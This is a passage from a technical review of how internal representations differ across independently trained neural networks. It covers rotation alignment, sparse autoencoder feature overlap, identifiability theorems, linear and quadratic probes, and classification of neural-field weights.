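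The small transformer provides evidence against the claim. The distances for the independently trained copies were between 10.80 and 11.25, which McCann counts as a match because they are within 5 percent of the expected 11.31. But by the formula above, a distance of 10.80 means a trace of 5.7, whereas a random rotation would have a trace of 0, give or take 1. The architecture may explain this, because every copy receives the same fixed code for a token's position, which takes up six dimensions. If those six axes coincide in all copies and everything else is random, the expected trace is 6 and the expected distance is 10.77. The rotation would then be random only in the other directions.

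Low-rank activations cause a different problem. If the activations vary along far fewer than 512 directions, noise or an arbitrary choice by the software determines the rest of the fitted rotation. McCann describes the activations before Pythia's first block as extremely low-rank, and the rotations there look as random as everywhere else, as expected if most of the rotation were arbitrary. If the seeds shared many axes, it would still show in the trace, but a test of uniform randomness should use only the directions with large singular values, which the activations determine well.

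There are also reasons to expect a few special axes in a transformer's residual stream. AdamW, the optimiser that McCann used for the small transformer, scales each weight's update separately, so training treats the original axes differently from rotated ones even where the architecture does not. Large language models often have a few coordinates with much larger activations than the rest. A single such axis could carry a large part of the variance, yet if two seeds shared it, the expected distance would fall only from 32.00 to 31.97, well inside the range from 31.94 to 32.03 that covers the middle 80 percent of McCann's rotations. If the axis had a different position in each seed, the trace would not change.

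Kapoor and colleagues' results for vision transformers are consistent with the Pythia results, since randomly rotating the activations did not make units any harder to match. Most directions in one seed probably bear no relation to the same coordinates in another. That is enough to make a shared probe fail, even if the rotations are not uniformly random.

### Decoder directions that match too well

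One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the idea that the representations of different seeds differ by a random rotation. Besides transferring one autoencoder between seeds, McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and compared their decoder directions. In the middle layers of Pythia, at least 99 percent of features had a match in the other seed's dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity between a feature and its closest match was between 0.91 and 0.93.

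If one seed's activations are a randomly rotated copy of another's, the decoder directions of autoencoders trained on them should be randomly rotated too. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest to any given direction has a cosine of only about 0.16. An autoencoder's output has to reproduce its input, so its decoder must write in the same coordinates that its encoder reads. This contradicts McCann's explanation that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

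A more likely explanation is that the autoencoders began with the same random dictionary. If training then moved the directions only a little, they would still match at the end, whatever the two language models had learned. McCann doesn't say how the autoencoders were initialised, but used only 65,536 tokens of text to train and evaluate them. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained theirs on 8 billion. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, had started from the same seed. They think an earlier success in matching features between layers probably depended on this shared seed.

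Training the autoencoders again from different starting dictionaries would show whether the original match came from the shared starting dictionary. A drop in the average cosine to around 0.16 would mean that it did.

Some evidence for shared features comes from measures other than decoder cosines, although McCann describes the literature on comparing models as relying almost entirely on decoder cosines. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from different models by how strongly their activations correlate, and compared groups of features with measures that ignore rotation. They found high correlations between individual features and even greater similarity between groups of features for related concepts, such as emotions.

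### Two autoencoders on one network

Comparing dictionaries has a further drawback, because two autoencoders can learn different features even from the same network. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the autoencoders' starting weights. They paired the features one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

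By this standard, two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features. EleutherAI reported 53 percent under the same definition in an earlier write-up. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35 percent of one autoencoder's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

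Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted with 86.5 percent accuracy where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. Each autoencoder seems to find only some of the interpretable directions in the layer.

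The overlap between two autoencoders' features depends a lot on their design and training. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries and more simultaneously active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Most of their autoencoders used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. Those with ReLU and a penalty on total feature strength, the type that McCann used, overlapped more. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that over 90 percent of features were shared. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) is more optimistic, reporting that suitable choices can achieve an average similarity of about 0.8 between matched features.

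When a feature from one language model has no counterpart in another model's dictionary, the cause may therefore be the second autoencoder rather than the second model. To tell which, an experimenter can train two autoencoders on the same model from different starting weights and use their overlap as a ceiling. If that overlap is 42 percent, an overlap of 40 percent between two models would be almost as high as the method could show. McCann's feature correlations use the same autoencoder for both seeds, so their low values after rotation cannot come from differences between dictionaries.

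## Networks with identical outputs: what must match inside and what need not

The Pythia seeds disagreed on many individual answers, so some of their internal differences may reflect different abilities. If two instances instead give exactly the same output for every input, their activations in some layers must match up to a linear map, and alignment can then make a pooled probe work. In other layers, the activations can still differ so much that one instance encodes a quantity that the other lacks.

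### Equal probabilities fix the last layer up to a linear map

Most classifiers and language models compute their probabilities in the same way. The last hidden layer turns an input x into activations h(x) with n coordinates. Every possible output y, such as a class or a next token, has a learned vector v(y), also with n coordinates. The probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(h(x) · v(y)) / Σⱼ exp(h(x) · v(j)).

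*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives a short proof that if two such models produce the same output probabilities, an invertible linear map turns the last-layer activations of one into those of the other.

1. Pick two outputs a and b and divide their probabilities. The denominators cancel, so log[p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = h(x) · (v(a) − v(b)).
2. The second instance, with activations h′ and output vectors v′, has the same probabilities. Therefore h(x) · (v(a) − v(b)) = h′(x) · (v′(a) − v′(b)).
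3. Keep b fixed and repeat this for n different outputs a. Stack the n difference vectors of the first instance as the rows of a matrix D, and those of the second as D′. Then D h(x) = D′ h′(x).
4. If D and D′ are invertible, h′(x) = A h(x), where A = D′⁻¹D.

The matrices D and D′ contain only weights, so the same A works for every input.

The fourth step requires that we can choose outputs that make both matrices invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This takes at least n + 1 outputs. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 units in its last layer and about 50,000 tokens, far more than the minimum of 769. A ten-class classifier with 512 units in its last layer has only nine independent differences between outputs, so equal outputs fix nine combinations of the activations and leave the other 503 directions unconstrained.

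Two instances with two units and three outputs illustrate the theorem. The first has output vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) for outputs a, b and c, and the second has (0, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1). If the first instance has activations (h₁, h₂), the second must have (½h₁ − h₂, ½h₁) to give the same probabilities. For example, activations of (2, 1) in the first correspond to (0, 1) in the second, and both instances give a, b and c probabilities of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.

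Lee and Kondor extend the theorem to models that also add a learned constant, or bias, to each output's score. These constants add a fixed vector to each side in step 3, so the result is an affine map, h′ = Ah + c, a linear map plus a shift.

Real models never have exactly equal probabilities, but Roeder and colleagues found the predicted tendency. In a small simulation with 18 classes and a two-unit last layer, the canonical correlation between two trained networks rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. They also compared four GPT-2 models of different sizes on about 2,000 sentences, and the last layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers did. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ in both their outputs and their numbers of units.

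### What the theorem does and does not do for a pooled probe

In the two-unit case, suppose we want to recover h₁, the log-odds of output b over output a. The probe (1, 0) recovers it exactly in the first instance, as does (0, 2) in the second. The theorem implies that linear probes fitted separately to each instance always do equally well, because any direction w in one instance has a counterpart in the other.

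Fitting one probe to pooled data from both instances still fails. If h₁ and h₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the best single probe for both instances has an R² of 0.55. The first instance's probe has an R² of −0.25 when applied to the second.

Alignment fixes this, but it has to do more than rotate. The map A stretches some directions and squeezes others, and Procrustes cannot undo that because it only finds the best rotation. The first instance's probe scores 0.76 on the second after that rotation and 1 after an unrestricted linear map. Rotations worked well for the real networks in the last two sections, so something in training besides the equal outputs must have limited the stretching.

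### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

When an affine map relates two instances, a fair comparison of their per-instance scores needs a family of probes that is closed under affine maps. If a probe f reads a quantity from h, and g is the affine map from h to h′, then f(g⁻¹(h′)) gives the same readings from h′. A closed family that contains f also contains this second probe. With a family that is not closed, a quantity can look readable in one instance and unreadable in the other, although both contain the same information.

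Lee and Kondor consider families made up of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of continuous functions. They prove that the only closed ones are the family containing only zero and the families of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes with an offset are the polynomials of degree at most 1. Quadratic probes, of degree at most 2, also use squares of the activations and products of pairs. On 512 units, a full quadratic probe has 131,841 coefficients, compared with 513 for a linear one.

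A quadratic probe needs fewer coefficients if it uses only a few products, each of two linear readings of the layer. Changing coordinates changes the readings but not the number of products. Keeping only a few products of individual units does not work, because the product of two units generally becomes a sum of many terms in new coordinates. Lee and Kondor tested a full quadratic probe and one restricted to 50 terms on a quadratic quantity in 64 dimensions, using 20 random affine maps. When they converted the full probe to the new coordinates by formula, its predictions changed by no more than about 10⁻¹¹. The probe restricted to the same 50 terms in the new coordinates had an average R² of −18.3.

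The theorem still allows sensible nonlinear probes other than polynomials. Small neural networks with freely adjustable first-layer weights are also closed under affine maps, because those weights can absorb the map. The theorem does not cover them because adding two such networks gives a larger network, so the family is not a set of weighted sums of fixed functions.

Even a linear probe's score can depend on the network's coordinates, because of how the probe is fitted. Ridge regression, a common method, penalises the squared length of the probe's weight vector w. Rotating the activations doesn't change the length of the w needed to make the same predictions, but stretching them can, so two networks with the same information can get different scores when labelled data are scarce. A penalty that pushes individual weights to zero favours probes that use few units, so rotating the activations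 can also change the score.

### When outputs are only nearly equal

Suppose that, for a picture of a truck, one instance assigns probabilities of 0.999 to "truck", 0.0009 to "automobile" and 0.0001 to "horse", and another instance swaps the last two probabilities. The KL divergence between these predictions is only 0.0018, but the log-odds of "automobile" over "horse" are 2.2 in the first instance and −2.2 in the second. The proof above recovers the activations from such log-odds, so two instances can have very different activations even when their probabilities are nearly equal.

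*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have nearly identical output distributions but dissimilar activations. In the paper's construction, each label has an output vector of length ρ, and the activations for inputs with that label cluster near the vector. A second model has the same clusters and vectors but assigns them to different labels. Both models give the highest probability to the same label for every input. As ρ grows, the probabilities of all other labels approach zero, and so does the KL divergence between the models, but the activations don't change. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the models never exceeded 0.001.

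Such a rearrangement can make even per-instance linear probes fail. If clusters for cars, trucks, dogs and cats lie at the corners of a square, in that order around it, a straight line separates vehicles from animals, and a linear probe for "vehicle" has an R² of 1 on the cluster centres. If the order is car, dog, truck, cat, the vehicles are at opposite corners. The category is then a product of two signs, as in the earlier example of nonlinear encoding, so a quadratic probe can read it but the best linear probe has an R² of 0. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other. In three or more dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate any grouping of four clusters.

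Nielsen and colleagues found rearranged clusters in real image classifiers too. They trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with only two units in the last layer. In one network, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between them was 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close. The experiment shows that networks with nearly equal loss can differ inside, but not how often networks with nearly identical outputs do. Rearrangements are also unusually likely to matter in a layer with only two units.

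A measure of closeness between outputs can guarantee similar activations only if it gives enough weight to unlikely outputs. Nielsen and colleagues propose a distance that compares log-probabilities, rescales them for each label, and takes the largest remaining variation over labels and inputs. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2nε, where n is the number of units in the layer and a dissimilarity of 0 means that the representations match up to a suitable linear map. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2n). That threshold is 0.25 for the two-unit networks, whose measured distance was about 1.55, and less than 0.001 for a layer of 512 units.

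Lee and Kondor's bound uses the scores that enter the exponential instead of the probabilities. If two models' scores differ by a mean squared amount of at most ε², a linear map can take the first model's activations to within a mean squared distance of ε²/σ² of the second's, where σ is the smallest singular value of the second model's matrix of output vectors. If those output vectors all have very small components along some direction, σ is small and the guarantee is weak.

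Ordinary training does not directly produce either kind of closeness, because its loss depends on the probability of the correct output and hardly changes with how a confident model ranks the unlikely outputs. Increasing model size may help. When Nielsen and colleagues trained a small classifier from twenty random seeds at each of several widths from 16 to 256 units, the wider networks were closer in log-probability and had more similar activations.

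### Layers before the last

Probes more often read from middle layers, where further nonlinear layers stand between the activations and the outputs. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives a result for these layers by allowing some error. It calls a representation nearly identifiable if the best map of an allowed kind brings the activations of any two perfectly trained instances within ε of each other. This definition concerns agreement between instances, which a pooled probe needs. It does not require the activations to match the true factors behind the data, which the paper treats as a separate and stronger property.

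The idea behind the theorem is simplest when the later layers preserve all distances. If two instances have equal outputs, any two inputs are equally far apart in both sets of outputs, and therefore in both sets of middle-layer activations. Only rotations, reflections and shifts preserve all distances, so one of these must relate the two instances. If the later layers instead stretch or squeeze small distances by a factor of up to 1 + L, the remaining error is at most

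ε = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model. The square root makes this a demanding bound. It is 0 for L = 0, but already 0.14 · cΔ for a distortion of 1 percent and 0.46 · cΔ for 10 percent.

Nelson and colleagues tested the prediction on pairs of autoencoders for handwritten digits, controlling the distortion through the shape of the nonlinearity. When the distortion was lower, the error after the best rotation was smaller. The researchers acknowledge that the condition is hard to check in large networks. Their theorem also assumes infinite data and perfect training, so ε measures how far the activations can differ when the outputs already agree. Lee and Kondor's bound addresses errors in the outputs, but only for the last layer.

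The table gives the average error measured on pretrained networks after each kind of map, as a fraction of the diameter of the cloud of activations.

| Pair of networks | Reordering of units | Rotation, reflection, shift and overall scale | Unrestricted linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia-160M models | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Two ResNet-18 classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Most of the improvement over reordering comes from the rotation, which agrees with the earlier results for image and language models. Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of the language models as excellent, but an error of 13 percent of the diameter could still spoil a probe for a weakly encoded quantity.

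They also tried to find the rotation without paired activations, using independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which a network's activations are as statistically independent as possible. If two networks have nearly the same activations up to a linear map, and those activations meet the method's assumptions, it should find the same axes in both, apart from their order and signs. This gave 25 percent of the improvement that a fitted rotation gave over reordering in the Pythia pair, and 40 percent in the ResNet pair. Good anchors are therefore the better choice when they are available.

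The guarantee does not hold if a later layer ignores some direction, because the layer reduces all distances along it to zero and no finite L can satisfy the condition on distances. Equal outputs then give no information about what the earlier layer stores along that direction.

### Same outputs, different contents

A two-layer linear network shows the consequences. It computes its hidden activations as h = W₁x and its output as W₂h. The input has two independent coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the task is to output x₁. These three instances all output x₁ exactly for every input.

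| Instance | W₁ | W₂ | Hidden activations | R² of the best probe for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [1, 0; 0, 1] | (1, 0) | (x₁, x₂) | 1 |
| B | [1, 0; 0, 0] | (1, 0) | (x₁, 0) | 0 |
| C | [1, 1; 0, 1] | (1, −1) | (x₁ + x₂, x₂) | 1 |

The hidden layers of A and C encode the same quantities in different coordinates. C mixes x₂ into its first hidden unit, and its output layer subtracts it. An invertible linear map turns one network's activations into the other's, so a probe fitted on one can work on the other after alignment. B doesn't encode x₂, so a probe can't read it there. B's outputs still match A's because A never uses x₂ after the hidden layer.

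The linear identifiability theorem does not apply here because it requires output vectors that span the hidden layer. These networks have two hidden units and a single output, so their output weights span only one direction. The task does not determine what the networks encode in the remaining direction.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the weights that solve a given task in networks of this kind. They divide input directions into those that matter to the task, those that vary in the data but do not matter, and those that never vary in the data. A hidden layer has to keep the first group. It may carry the second in almost any form, as long as the output layer can cancel whatever gets mixed into the useful signal. Braun and colleagues could even choose weights that made the activations for a set of items form the outline of an elephant,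 while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy of categories.

They also let the weights drift randomly among perfect solutions and tracked the activations. A linear decoder fitted at the start soon became inaccurate, although the network's outputs on the task never changed. A probe pooled across networks has the same problem, which arises here within a single network, even for quantities that every solution encodes, because the direction encoding them keeps changing.

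When they used linear regression to predict one solution's activations from another's, the result depended mainly on the kind of solution, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Solutions that carried irrelevant inputs were good predictors of solutions that left them out, but not the reverse. The same asymmetry holds between A and B. Deleting x₂ from A's activations gives B's, but nothing computed from B's activations can recover x₂. A high score in one direction is therefore no evidence that two networks contain the same quantities.

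### Which pressures select a common geometry

Training usually favours some perfect solutions over others. If all were equally likely, a probe for an unused quantity would succeed or fail by luck. Braun and colleagues derive which preferences lead to a common geometry. We can easily check their results on the three small instances by adding independent noise of variance s² either to both inputs or to every weight. The last column omits a term that is the same for all three instances.

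| Instance | Sum of squared weights | Extra squared error from noisy inputs | Extra squared error from noisy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | s² | 4s² |
| B | 2 | s² | 3s² |
| C | 5 | s² | 7s² |

Input noise cannot distinguish the instances, because its effect depends only on the function from input to output, which all three share. Braun and colleagues find that robustness to input noise favours certain functions on directions missing from the training data, but still allows the hidden layer to carry irrelevant quantities. Good performance on new data does not constrain the hidden layer either.

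Small weights and robustness to noisy weights favour B. The solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights represent only what the task needs. They all share a geometry but can differ by a rotation, like the linear autoencoders with weight decay that Shi and colleagues studied. The solutions most robust to noisy weights also share a geometry, but it can differ from the small-weight geometry when the inputs are correlated or have unequal variances. Networks trained for small weights could therefore differ in geometry from networks trained for robustness, even if the networks within each group shared one.

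This kind of selection both helps and limits a pooled probe. A rotation is enough to make a probe for x₁ work on any rotated copy of B. But none of the copies still encodes x₂, because the selection that makes the instances comparable also removes quantities that the task does not need.

These results describe which solutions exist and which score best on a given criterion, regardless of the training method. Real training may stop far from the best-scoring ones. The starting weights matter because a wide random layer already encodes almost any smooth quantity, as Kutluozen and colleagues showed, and a network that changes little during training may keep it. The training recipe sets the size of the starting weights and any penalty on large weights, so neither varies with the seed. A mixture of instances like A and B therefore seems more likely when recipes differ than when only the seed does.

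### Nonlinear networks

Braun and colleagues found the same freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. They changed its activations for 1,024 images until the activations together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. In another experiment, they enlarged networks in ways that preserved the outputs exactly, for example by adding units with outgoing weights of zero. Noise in the weights harmed the enlarged networks more than the originals. Networks with duplicated units were harmed less than the other enlarged networks, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

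Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give a more complete account for networks with one hidden layer. Here a feature is one hidden unit's activations across all inputs. Every symmetry they consider adds, duplicates or rescales features, or undoes such changes. The table of inner products between the inputs' hidden activations, from which CKA also starts, then splits into an essential part, which comes from features needed to compute the function, and an auxiliary part, which comes from features whose contributions to the output are zero or cancel.

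Essential features, those present in the smallest version of a network, are the safe targets for a probe. In a tanh network, each one also appears in every larger version that these symmetries produce, though its scale or sign may differ. This is less certain in a ReLU network, where a unit that computes ReLU(z) can be replaced by one that computes ReLU(−z) if other units make up the difference. The new unit is zero wherever the original was active, so even an essential feature may not be readable in the same form.

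Auxiliary features have no such limits, and wider networks have room for more of them. Theiss and colleagues measured how well a network's table of inner products correlates with a fixed reference table. For ReLU and related units, the range of correlations possible among networks that compute the same function grows with width, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. If the test inputs are few enough relative to their dimension, as with up to 785 images of 784 pixels each, the correlation can usually get arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. But the width that guarantees the full range is large. With 100 test images, it is 4,949 units more than the width of the smallest network that computes the function.

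As in the linear case, choosing the smallest weights removes the auxiliary part if the essential features alone can reproduce the whole function at the given width. Each essential feature then affects the geometry according to its contribution to the output. For ReLU networks, the geometry is unique if the features also satisfy an independence condition that determines how much each unit and its mirror image contribute. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their symmetries cover every pair of networks with the same function, and they do not treat deeper networks, where computation could shift between whole layers, so networks with the same function may differ in more ways than these symmetries describe.

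### Why no alignment can restore a missing quantity

If an experimenter pools instances A and B to predict x₂, the best probe reads the second unit and has an R² of 0.50, the average of a perfect score on A and a score of 0 on B. The ten toy instances with orthogonal directions also scored 0.50, and alignment raised their score to 0.91. Alignment cannot raise the score for A and B, because their activations, (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, 0), already agree as closely as possible. Reporting each instance separately distinguishes the two cases, whereas the average before alignment is the same in both.

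A map fitted to the task's labels can hide the problem. Model stitching, for example, tests whether two networks are compatible by training a layer to connect the early layers of one to the later layers of another. Good performance after stitching does not show that the two networks carry the same information. Smith et al. (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched networks trained on entirely different tasks and types of data, and even on clustered random noise, into image classifiers.

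Quantities in real data are seldom independent, which can further hide the loss. If x₂ had a correlation of 0.6 with x₁, a linear probe on B could predict x₂ with an R² of 0.36 by reading x₁. To test whether B encodes x₂ itself, the experimenter has to vary x₂ while holding x₁ fixed, and B's activations then do not change.

Alignment cannot recover x₂ from B, whether the map is a rotation, an unrestricted linear map or a nonlinear one. B's activations depend only on x₁, so two inputs that differ only in x₂ have identical activations, and these remain identical after any map. Alignment can translate only between the coordinates of networks that all encode the quantity.

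## One network per signal: reading a label from thousands of separate fits

In most of the examples so far, the quantity of interest has varied from one input to the next. It can also belong to a whole network, as in the earlier example of a person's age. A neural field is a small network trained to reproduce a single signal, such as an image or a three-dimensional shape. For an image, it takes the coordinates of a point and returns the colour there:

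f(x, y) = (r, g, b).

Evaluating the network at every pixel reproduces the image, so its weights serve as a copy of the image. A dataset of 60,000 images becomes 60,000 networks, or fits, and a label such as "cat" applies to a whole fit. Trying to read such labels from trained networks is part of a field that *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes as treating weights as data.

The usual benchmarks are MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) describes a version in which each image has its own network with two hidden layers of 32 sine units, and each training image has ten more fits from different random starting weights. A network of this size for a greyscale image has 1,185 weights and biases. Because sine is an odd function,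 units can change sign as well as swap places without changing the output, so each fit has at least 10⁹⁰ equivalent versions.

A reader is a model that predicts the label from a fitted network's weights. Each fit has only one label, so the sample size is the number of fits, and a separate probe can't be trained for each network. The reader has to learn across fits whose coordinates don't match. If it fails, an experimenter can evaluate each fit at every pixel and give the resulting image to an ordinary image classifier. If that works, the fits contain the label, and the problem is how the reader processes the weights.

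The failure can be almost complete. *Weight-Space Mixture-of-Experts for Implicit Neural Representation Classification* (Janik and Byra, 2026) reports that a plain neural network given the weights as one long list correctly classified 17.6 percent of MNIST digits, where chance is about 10 percent. A classifier whose output does not depend on the order of the hidden units got 85.7 percent right.

### Starting every fit from the same weights

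One can also change the fits instead of the classifier that reads them. In *How to Train Neural Field Representations*, Papa, Valperga and colleagues (2023) compared using the same random starting weights for every signal in a dataset with drawing new ones for each signal. The table gives the percentage of fits classified correctly, averaged over 110 collections of fits with different network widths and training lengths.

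| Signals (ten classes each) | Separate random starts | One shared random start |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 37 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19 | 27 |
| MicroImageNet (larger photographs) | 14 | 20 |
| ShapeNet (three-dimensional shapes) | 32 | 71 |

These averages include many poor settings. With well-chosen settings, the three readers that Papa and colleagues tested scored 94 to 96 percent on MNIST, 40 to 44 percent on CIFAR-10, and 83 to 91 percent on ShapeNet.

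The reader used for the table's results already ignored the order of the units, so reordering cannot explain the gain. Two fits of the same image from different starting weights must also differ in other ways. De Luigi, Cardace and colleagues (2023) suggest one such difference in *Deep Learning on Implicit Neural Representations of Shapes*. The first layer of a sine network turns the coordinates into waves, and the later layers build the signal from these waves and their harmonics. Fits from different starting weights have different waves, and reordering the units cannot make them match.

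The starting weights also act as noise. Suppose each final weight is its starting value, with variance 1, plus a change with variance 0.01 that contains everything the fit learned about the image. If each fit has its own start, the starting values have 100 times the variance of the changes. A shared start removes this noise because the starting values are then the same in every fit. Subtracting each fit's own starting weights would also remove it, but would not fix the mismatch between units, because the same change to a weight has a different effect on a unit that responds to a different pattern.

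Papa and colleagues found that fits with a common start moved further apart the longer they were trained. Classification accuracy rose with reconstruction quality at first, then fell once the networks overfitted, matching the signal at the training points but not between them. They attribute the fall to both the spread and the overfitting. Since both increase with training, their comparison can't show how much each contributes. Wider networks also reproduced the signals better but were harder to classify.

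Papa and colleagues also sorted the weights, without using labels, into as many clusters as there were classes. The clusters agreed better with the true classes when the fits shared a starting point, though less so for photographs than for digits and shapes. The clustering compares weights position by position, so it can miss similarities between separately started fits even where reordering their weights would make them match. The result shows that a shared start gives similar signals similar weights, but it does not show that separately started fits contain less information.

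### Repeated fits of the same chair

De Luigi and colleagues relied on fits that started from the same weights to train inr2vec, a reader of three-dimensional shapes. Each fit takes a point in space and returns, for example, its distance from the shape's surface. The reader's encoder applies the same layers to every row of the fit's weight matrices, then takes the maximum over the rows to produce an embedding of 1,024 numbers. The maximum makes the order of the rows irrelevant, but the order of the entries within each row, which correspond to the units of a neighbouring layer, still matters. De Luigi and colleagues write that training such an encoder would be impossible if weights in the same position had different roles in different fits.

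Ten networks were fitted to each of four chairs from the same starting weights, to test whether a shared start gives repeatable results. Each chair's ten embeddings were close to one another and further from those of the other chairs.

They then fitted one shape twice and measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of fitted weights. The error hardly changed when both fits had the same starting weights, but it rose sharply between the two ends when the starting weights differed. This is good evidence that two fits of the same shape from the same starting weights use their units in the same way, since averaging weights with different roles would normally make the output worse.

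The evidence is weaker for networks fitted to different shapes. De Luigi and colleagues used an algorithm that looks for the reordering of units that best matches two networks' weights. When the networks started from the same weights, the algorithm's best reordering left every unit in place, even if the shapes differed. When they started from different weights, the best reordering was far from the original order. But if weights move only a little during fitting, each unit will best match the unit that started with the same weights, even if the two have learned to do different things.

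The embeddings are still useful. A classifier trained on them identified 87.0 percent of the shapes in ModelNet40, which has 40 classes, while three standard methods that read points sampled from the surface scored 88.8 to 89.9 percent. For networks fitted to MNIST images, however, Janik and Byra list an accuracy of only 23.7 percent for inr2vec. A likely reason is that each network in the usual benchmark starts from a separate initialization.

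Fits are even easier to compare if they share most of their weights. One network can represent the whole dataset, with a short list of adjustments for each signal, so a model that predicts labels needs only the adjustments as input. But a shared network reproduces signals less accurately. On new shapes, De Luigi and colleagues measured an F-score (here, the agreement between the reconstructed and true surfaces) of 0.28 for a shared network and 0.49 for separate fits.

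### Learning the starting point

The studies by Papa and De Luigi and their colleagues produced the founding results, but the random shared initialization they used is no longer the best available. A shared initialization is still the standard way to give fits a common origin, according to *inr2action* (2026), but researchers now often train it rather than use a random one.

Gielisse and van Gemert (2025), in *End-to-End Implicit Neural Representations for Classification*, train it together with the reader. Every fit begins at the shared weights θ and takes a few steps that reduce its reconstruction error,

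φ ← φ − αᵢ ∇L(φ),

where φ is the fit's current weights, L is the reconstruction error and αᵢ holds a separate step size for every weight at step i. The reader receives the difference φ − θ and predicts the label. Gielisse and van Gemert then trace the reader's error back through the fitting steps and adjust θ and the step sizes to reduce it, along with the reconstruction error. Their reader is an ordinary transformer with no special treatment of symmetries.

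Janik and Byra kept this procedure but gave the transformer several specialised subnetworks and a rule that selects among them. With a larger model and altered copies of the training images, they reached 69.1 percent on CIFAR-10. The next table leaves out results that used altered copies. ScaleGMN is a reader built to allow for changes of order, scale and sign. ProbeGen and HiddenProbe use activations or outputs instead of weights.

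| Reader | Starting weights | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network on the list of weights | Separate | 17.6 | 19.9 | 11.4 |
| ScaleGMN | Separate | 96.6 | 80.8 | 38.8 |
| ProbeGen | Separate | 98.4 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
| HiddenProbe | Separate | 98.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 |
| Gielisse and van Gemert | Shared, trained with labels | 98.8 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| Janik and Byra | Shared, trained with labels | 99.1 | 90.7 | 65.0 |

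The last two rows use different and wider fits, so the table does not isolate the effect of the start. *Ensuring Semantics in Weights of Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) uses another method and reports similar accuracies of 98.1 percent on MNIST and 87.5 percent on Fashion-MNIST. Larger photographs remain difficult. Gielisse and van Gemert reached 60.8 percent on ten classes of ImageNet and 23.6 percent on all 1,000, and note that classifiers that use pixels still do much better.

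Using labels to choose coordinates can create false agreement between networks, as the section on alignment showed. The risk is smaller here because a new image is fitted using only its pixels and the common start, so its label cannot leak into the weights. But the accuracy scores come from networks trained to be readable, and ordinary fits, made only to reproduce their images, would be harder to read. In Janik and Byra's comparison, feeding the reader's error back into the start raised the accuracy of the 2025 method on CIFAR-10 from 43.8 to 56.9 percent. On the ten ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy from 47.0 to 56.8 percent but lowered reconstruction quality by 1.3 decibels.

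### Readers that ignore the order of the units

When someone else has already made the fits, the reader has to handle whatever order the units are in. This is awkward to do from the weights, because reordering one layer changes the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next, but it affects only that layer's activations. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) introduced HiddenProbe, which makes use of this property of activations.

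1. Choose N query inputs and use the same ones for every network. For image fits, these are points in the image. (The paper calls them probes, in a different sense from a probe that reads activations.)
2. Run them through a network and record the activation of every hidden unit.
3. Give each unit a list of its N activations, one for each query input.
4. Treat the lists from one layer as an unordered set and pass them to an encoder whose result does not depend on their order. This yields one vector per layer.
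5. Join the vectors of all the layers, add the network's final outputs for the query inputs, and predict the label from the result.

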